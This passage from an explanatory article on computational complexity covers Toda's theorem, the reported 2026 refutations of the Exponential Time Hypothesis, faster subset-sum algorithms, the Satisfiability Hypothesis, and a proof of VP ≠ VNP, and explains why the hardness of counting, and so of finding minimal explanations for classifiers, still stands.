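The first step replaces "is there a solution?" with "is the number of solutions odd?". It adds random conditions to the formula, each requiring an even or an odd number of true variables in some random set. Each condition removes about half of the satisfying assignments. Valiant and Vijay Vazirani showed in 1986 that, with the right number of conditions, a satisfiable formula is left with exactly one satisfying assignment with probability at least 1/8. An unsatisfiable formula always has zero satisfying assignments, which is an even number. Repeating the procedure makes the error small, and the same idea works at every level of the hierarchy.

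The second step removes the randomness by counting the random choices that lead to an odd number. It uses the polynomial f(x) = 4x³ + 3x⁴. If x is even, f(x) is a multiple of 4, and if x is odd, f(x) is one less than a multiple of 4. For example, f(2) = 80 and f(3) = 351 = 352 − 1. Applying f repeatedly gives the same pattern for multiples of 16, then 256, and so on.

After a few rounds, every even count has become a multiple of M and every odd count one less than a multiple of M, where M is larger than the number of random choices. The sum of the transformed counts over all random choices is itself a count in #P, because adding and multiplying counts corresponds to combining witnesses. The remainder when this sum is divided by M determines how many choices gave an odd count, and so whether most did.

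If counting were easy, the whole hierarchy would therefore collapse to P. BQP, the class of problems that quantum computers can solve in polynomial time with a small probability of error, would also equal P, because PP contains it. The counting hierarchy, which starts with P, PP and PP^PP, would collapse too, since access to a PP solver would no longer add any power to a polynomial-time algorithm. An algorithm could then find minimum δ-sufficient reasons in polynomial time for all three kinds of model compared earlier (decision trees, linear classifiers and Boolean circuits).

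### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Polynomial time is a coarse boundary, so researchers also used stronger assumptions about how slow an algorithm must be. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that for some c > 0, no algorithm solves 3SAT with n variables in 2^(cn) steps. The strong version (SETH) states that for every d < 1, there is some k for which no algorithm solves kSAT, whose clauses may have up to k literals, in 2^(dn) steps.

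Both are false. In October 2026, OpenAI announced an algorithm that takes

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

steps for any fixed k, apart from a polynomial factor. The exponent grows more slowly than cn for every c > 0. Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later with a separate algorithm, whose core an internal Claude model had found on 16 October without human input. Both companies also published proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Both algorithms count the satisfying assignments, so the counting version of ETH is false too.

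*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one form of OpenAI's algorithm with a small example. Five of the eight assignments satisfy the formula (x1 or x2) and (x2 or x3). We can score a clause "a or b" as a + b − ab, which is 1 if the clause is true and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the two scores for each assignment and adding up the products gives 5.

Counting would be easier if the clauses shared no variable, because we could count the solutions of each one separately and multiply. The algorithm therefore replaces x2 in the second clause with (1 − T)x2 + Tx3, and the total becomes 5 − 2T. At T = 1, the second clause contains only x3, so the total is the product of two separate counts, 3 × 1 = 3. The slope there is −2, so the total at T = 0 is 3 + 2 = 5, which is the true count.

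For larger formulas, the total is a polynomial in T of much higher degree. The algorithm evaluates the polynomial and its derivatives at several values of T where the formula splits into small groups of variables, then uses the results to reconstruct the value at T = 0. The groups may still be linked by a few summary numbers, such as how many variables in a group are true, and the algorithm tries every combination of their values. This version's exponent is slightly worse than the one above, which OpenAI obtained by combining tables of numbers along a network.

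The gain over trying all 2ⁿ assignments appears only for extremely large formulas. Szeider (2026) calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the faster form is an exhaustive search for every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 decimal digits. For the other form, the limit is 2^(10¹⁰) variables.

The proof does not guarantee a gain immediately above Szeider's lower limit. Dias and Lima traced its constants for formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable and found that the guaranteed running time falls below 2ⁿ only when the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits. According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), improved versions of Anthropic's method give no gain for general 3SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, while the observable universe has about 2²⁶⁶ atoms.

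### What this changes for knapsack problems

Two lower bounds for subset sum lose their basis. *Solve worst-case Subset Sum faster than O∗(2^(n/2))*, an open-problem page last checked in August 2026, lists both:

- Under ETH, no algorithm solves subset sum for n numbers in 2^(o(n)) steps, meaning fewer than 2^(cn) for every c > 0 once n is large enough.
- Under SETH, no algorithm takes T^(1−ε) · 2^(o(n)) steps for a target T, which limited how far anyone could improve on the pseudo-polynomial table.

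The reduction from #3SAT described earlier turns a formula with n variables and m clauses into a knapsack problem with 2n + 2m + 1 numbers. Under the counting version of ETH, this reduction also ruled out solving #Knapsack in 2^(o(n)) steps.

These lower bounds may still be true. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow points out that the new algorithm does not improve on known algorithms for subset sum. Using it requires writing the addition of the numbers as a logical formula. For n numbers with n binary digits each, the standard way needs about n² extra variables for the sums and carries. The algorithm would then take 2 to the power of nearly n² steps, far more than the 2ⁿ steps of trying every subset.

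An older assumption can replace ETH with little loss. Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt conjectured in 1990 that satisfiability cannot be solved in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps for inputs of length L and any ε > 0. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) prove that this Satisfiability Hypothesis is equivalent to the same bound for 3SAT, with the number of variables n in place of L. They also prove the corresponding equivalence for counting.

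Combined with the reduction to #Knapsack, the counting version implies that no algorithm can count knapsack solutions for n numbers in 2^(n^0.99) steps, or with any other exponent below 1 in place of 0.99. It also implies that no algorithm can find the size of the smallest δ-sufficient reason for a linear classifier with d features in 2^(d^0.99) steps, because about d calls to such an algorithm would be enough to find the knapsack count.

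The assumptions now stand as follows, with ε standing for any fixed positive number.

| Assumption | What it rules out | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis | kSAT in 2^((1−ε)n) steps for every k | False |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | 3SAT in 2^(o(n)) steps | False |
| Satisfiability Hypothesis | 3SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps | Open |
| Counting version of the Satisfiability Hypothesis | #3SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps | Open |
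| P ≠ NP | 3SAT in polynomial time | Open |
| FP ≠ #P | #3SAT in polynomial time | Open |

Each of the other assumptions implies FP ≠ #P, so refuting the strongest of them does not refute FP ≠ #P or undermine the theorem about explanations, which depends on it. To solve #3SAT in polynomial time, an algorithm would have to reduce the exponent in the running time from nearly n to a multiple of log n.

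The refutation may still be a reason for slightly less confidence. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch, Fortnow's co-author on the blog, distinguishes two arguments for P ≠ NP. The first is that many people have failed to find a fast algorithm for satisfiability, and the second is that such an algorithm would solve every problem in NP quickly. ETH had only the first kind of support. So did the conjectures that finding three numbers with sum zero in a list takes about n² steps and that finding all shortest paths in a network takes about n³. Anthropic reduced these exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995 in the same month.

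Past failures to find an algorithm now look like weaker evidence than they did in September. The second argument is stronger for counting than for satisfiability, because Toda's theorem implies that a fast counting algorithm would also make the whole polynomial hierarchy easy. But the argument only shows how surprising FP = #P would be, and gives no mathematical reason why such an algorithm cannot exist.

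### Faster subset sum, but not faster counting

In 1974 Ellis Horowitz and Sartaj Sahni solved subset sum in about 2^(n/2) steps with the two-list method described earlier for exact counting. For nearly fifty years nobody improved on it in the worst case. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2023) then reduced the number of steps by a factor of slightly more than √n in *Subset Sum in Time 2^(n/2) / poly(n)*.

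The exponent itself fell below n/2 in October 2026. OpenAI reduced it to 0.49n, and Li and Ye (2026), in *Subset Sum via Partial Match*, independently reduced it to (1/2 − 1/450,000)n, or about 0.499998n. Ignoring slower-growing factors, OpenAI's algorithm halves the work of a 2^(n/2) algorithm for every 100 numbers in the input, while Li and Ye's halves it for every 450,000. Li and Ye had found a candidate exponent of about 0.4997n in September, with help from OpenAI's models, but preferred the simpler proof of the weaker result.

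Their method starts by making the search larger. For the first third of the numbers, it writes each choice (0 for "leave out", 1 for "include") as the sum of two parts, where the first is 0 or 1 and the second is −1, 0 or 1. A 1 can be 1 + 0 or 0 + 1, and a 0 can be 0 + 0 or 1 + (−1), so every solution has 2^(n/3) representations. Finding one is enough, so the algorithm can use a random filter to discard most of the partial solutions.

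Some of the remaining pairs are false solutions, because they include a number twice (1 + 1) or a negative number of times (0 + (−1)). Li and Ye's main contribution is a fast way to rule these out. If the first third of the numbers has too few distinct sums for the filter to work well, the algorithm uses a different method.

This algorithm returns one solution or reports that none exists. It doesn't count solutions, and the number of representations its filter leaves is random, so that number doesn't determine how many solutions there are. According to Li and Ye, OpenAI's algorithm estimates a checksum over all subsets whose sum matches the target modulo a large prime, then subtracts the contribution of those whose sum isn't the target itself. The estimate is accurate enough to detect a solution, but it isn't an exact count either.

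The 1974 approach still seems to be the fastest known for exact knapsack counts with long weights, at about 2^(n/2) steps. Jin and colleagues and Chen and colleagues published knapsack-counting algorithms in late 2026, but these are approximation schemes.

### Why VP ≠ VNP does not prove that counting is hard

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof, also checked in Lean, that VP ≠ VNP. This statement, which Valiant proposed in 1979, is the algebraic analogue of the conjecture that counting is hard. An algebraic circuit builds a polynomial from variables and constants by addition and multiplication, and it can reuse intermediate results any number of times. VP contains the families of polynomials that small algebraic circuits can compute, provided that the number of variables and the degree are also polynomially bounded.

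VNP contains the polynomials obtained by summing a VP polynomial over all 0/1 values of some of its variables. A count of solutions has the same form, since it sums an easily computed 0 or 1 over all candidates. The determinant is in VP. The permanent, which has the same formula without the minus signs, is in VNP and is as hard as any polynomial in VNP over the real numbers.

The proof shows that the permanent of an n × n matrix needs algebraic circuits of size 2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3))). This bound is n raised to a power that grows with the cube root of log n, so it eventually exceeds every polynomial. The power grows very slowly and, ignoring constants, reaches 10 only when n has about a thousand binary digits.

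FP ≠ #P does not follow from VP ≠ VNP, even though computing permanents of 0/1 matrices is #P-complete. Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), also on Computational Complexity, that algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary computers. They have to produce exactly the right polynomial, whereas a counting algorithm only has to return the right number for matrices of 0s and 1s. The polynomials x and x², for instance, are different but agree whenever x is 0 or 1. An ordinary algorithm can also use the digits of a number to decide what to do next, which addition and multiplication alone do not allow.

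Fortnow gives an example of how different the two settings can be. Deciding whether a logical formula is ever true is NP-complete. The algebraic counterpart is deciding whether a small circuit computes a nonzero polynomial, which is easy with randomness because a nonzero polynomial of low degree is rarely zero at a random point.

The closest Boolean statement to VP ≠ VNP is that polynomial-size logical circuits with a depth of about (log n)² cannot compute all #P functions. VP ≠ VNP does not imply this statement, and the statement would not prove FP ≠ #P, because a polynomial-time algorithm may correspond to a much deeper circuit. The only established implication is from a Boolean separation to the algebraic one, and it requires a strong form of P ≠ NP (Naru News, *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture*).

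A proof that #P functions need logical circuits of more than polynomial size would establish FP ≠ #P, but the known lower bounds on circuit size are still very weak. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026) uses the new satisfiability algorithm to prove a bound for E^NP, the class of problems solvable in 2^(O(n)) steps with the help of a solver for NP. Some problem in this class needs circuits of size at least proportional to n√(log n) for infinitely many input lengths. This is the first bound for the class that grows faster than n.
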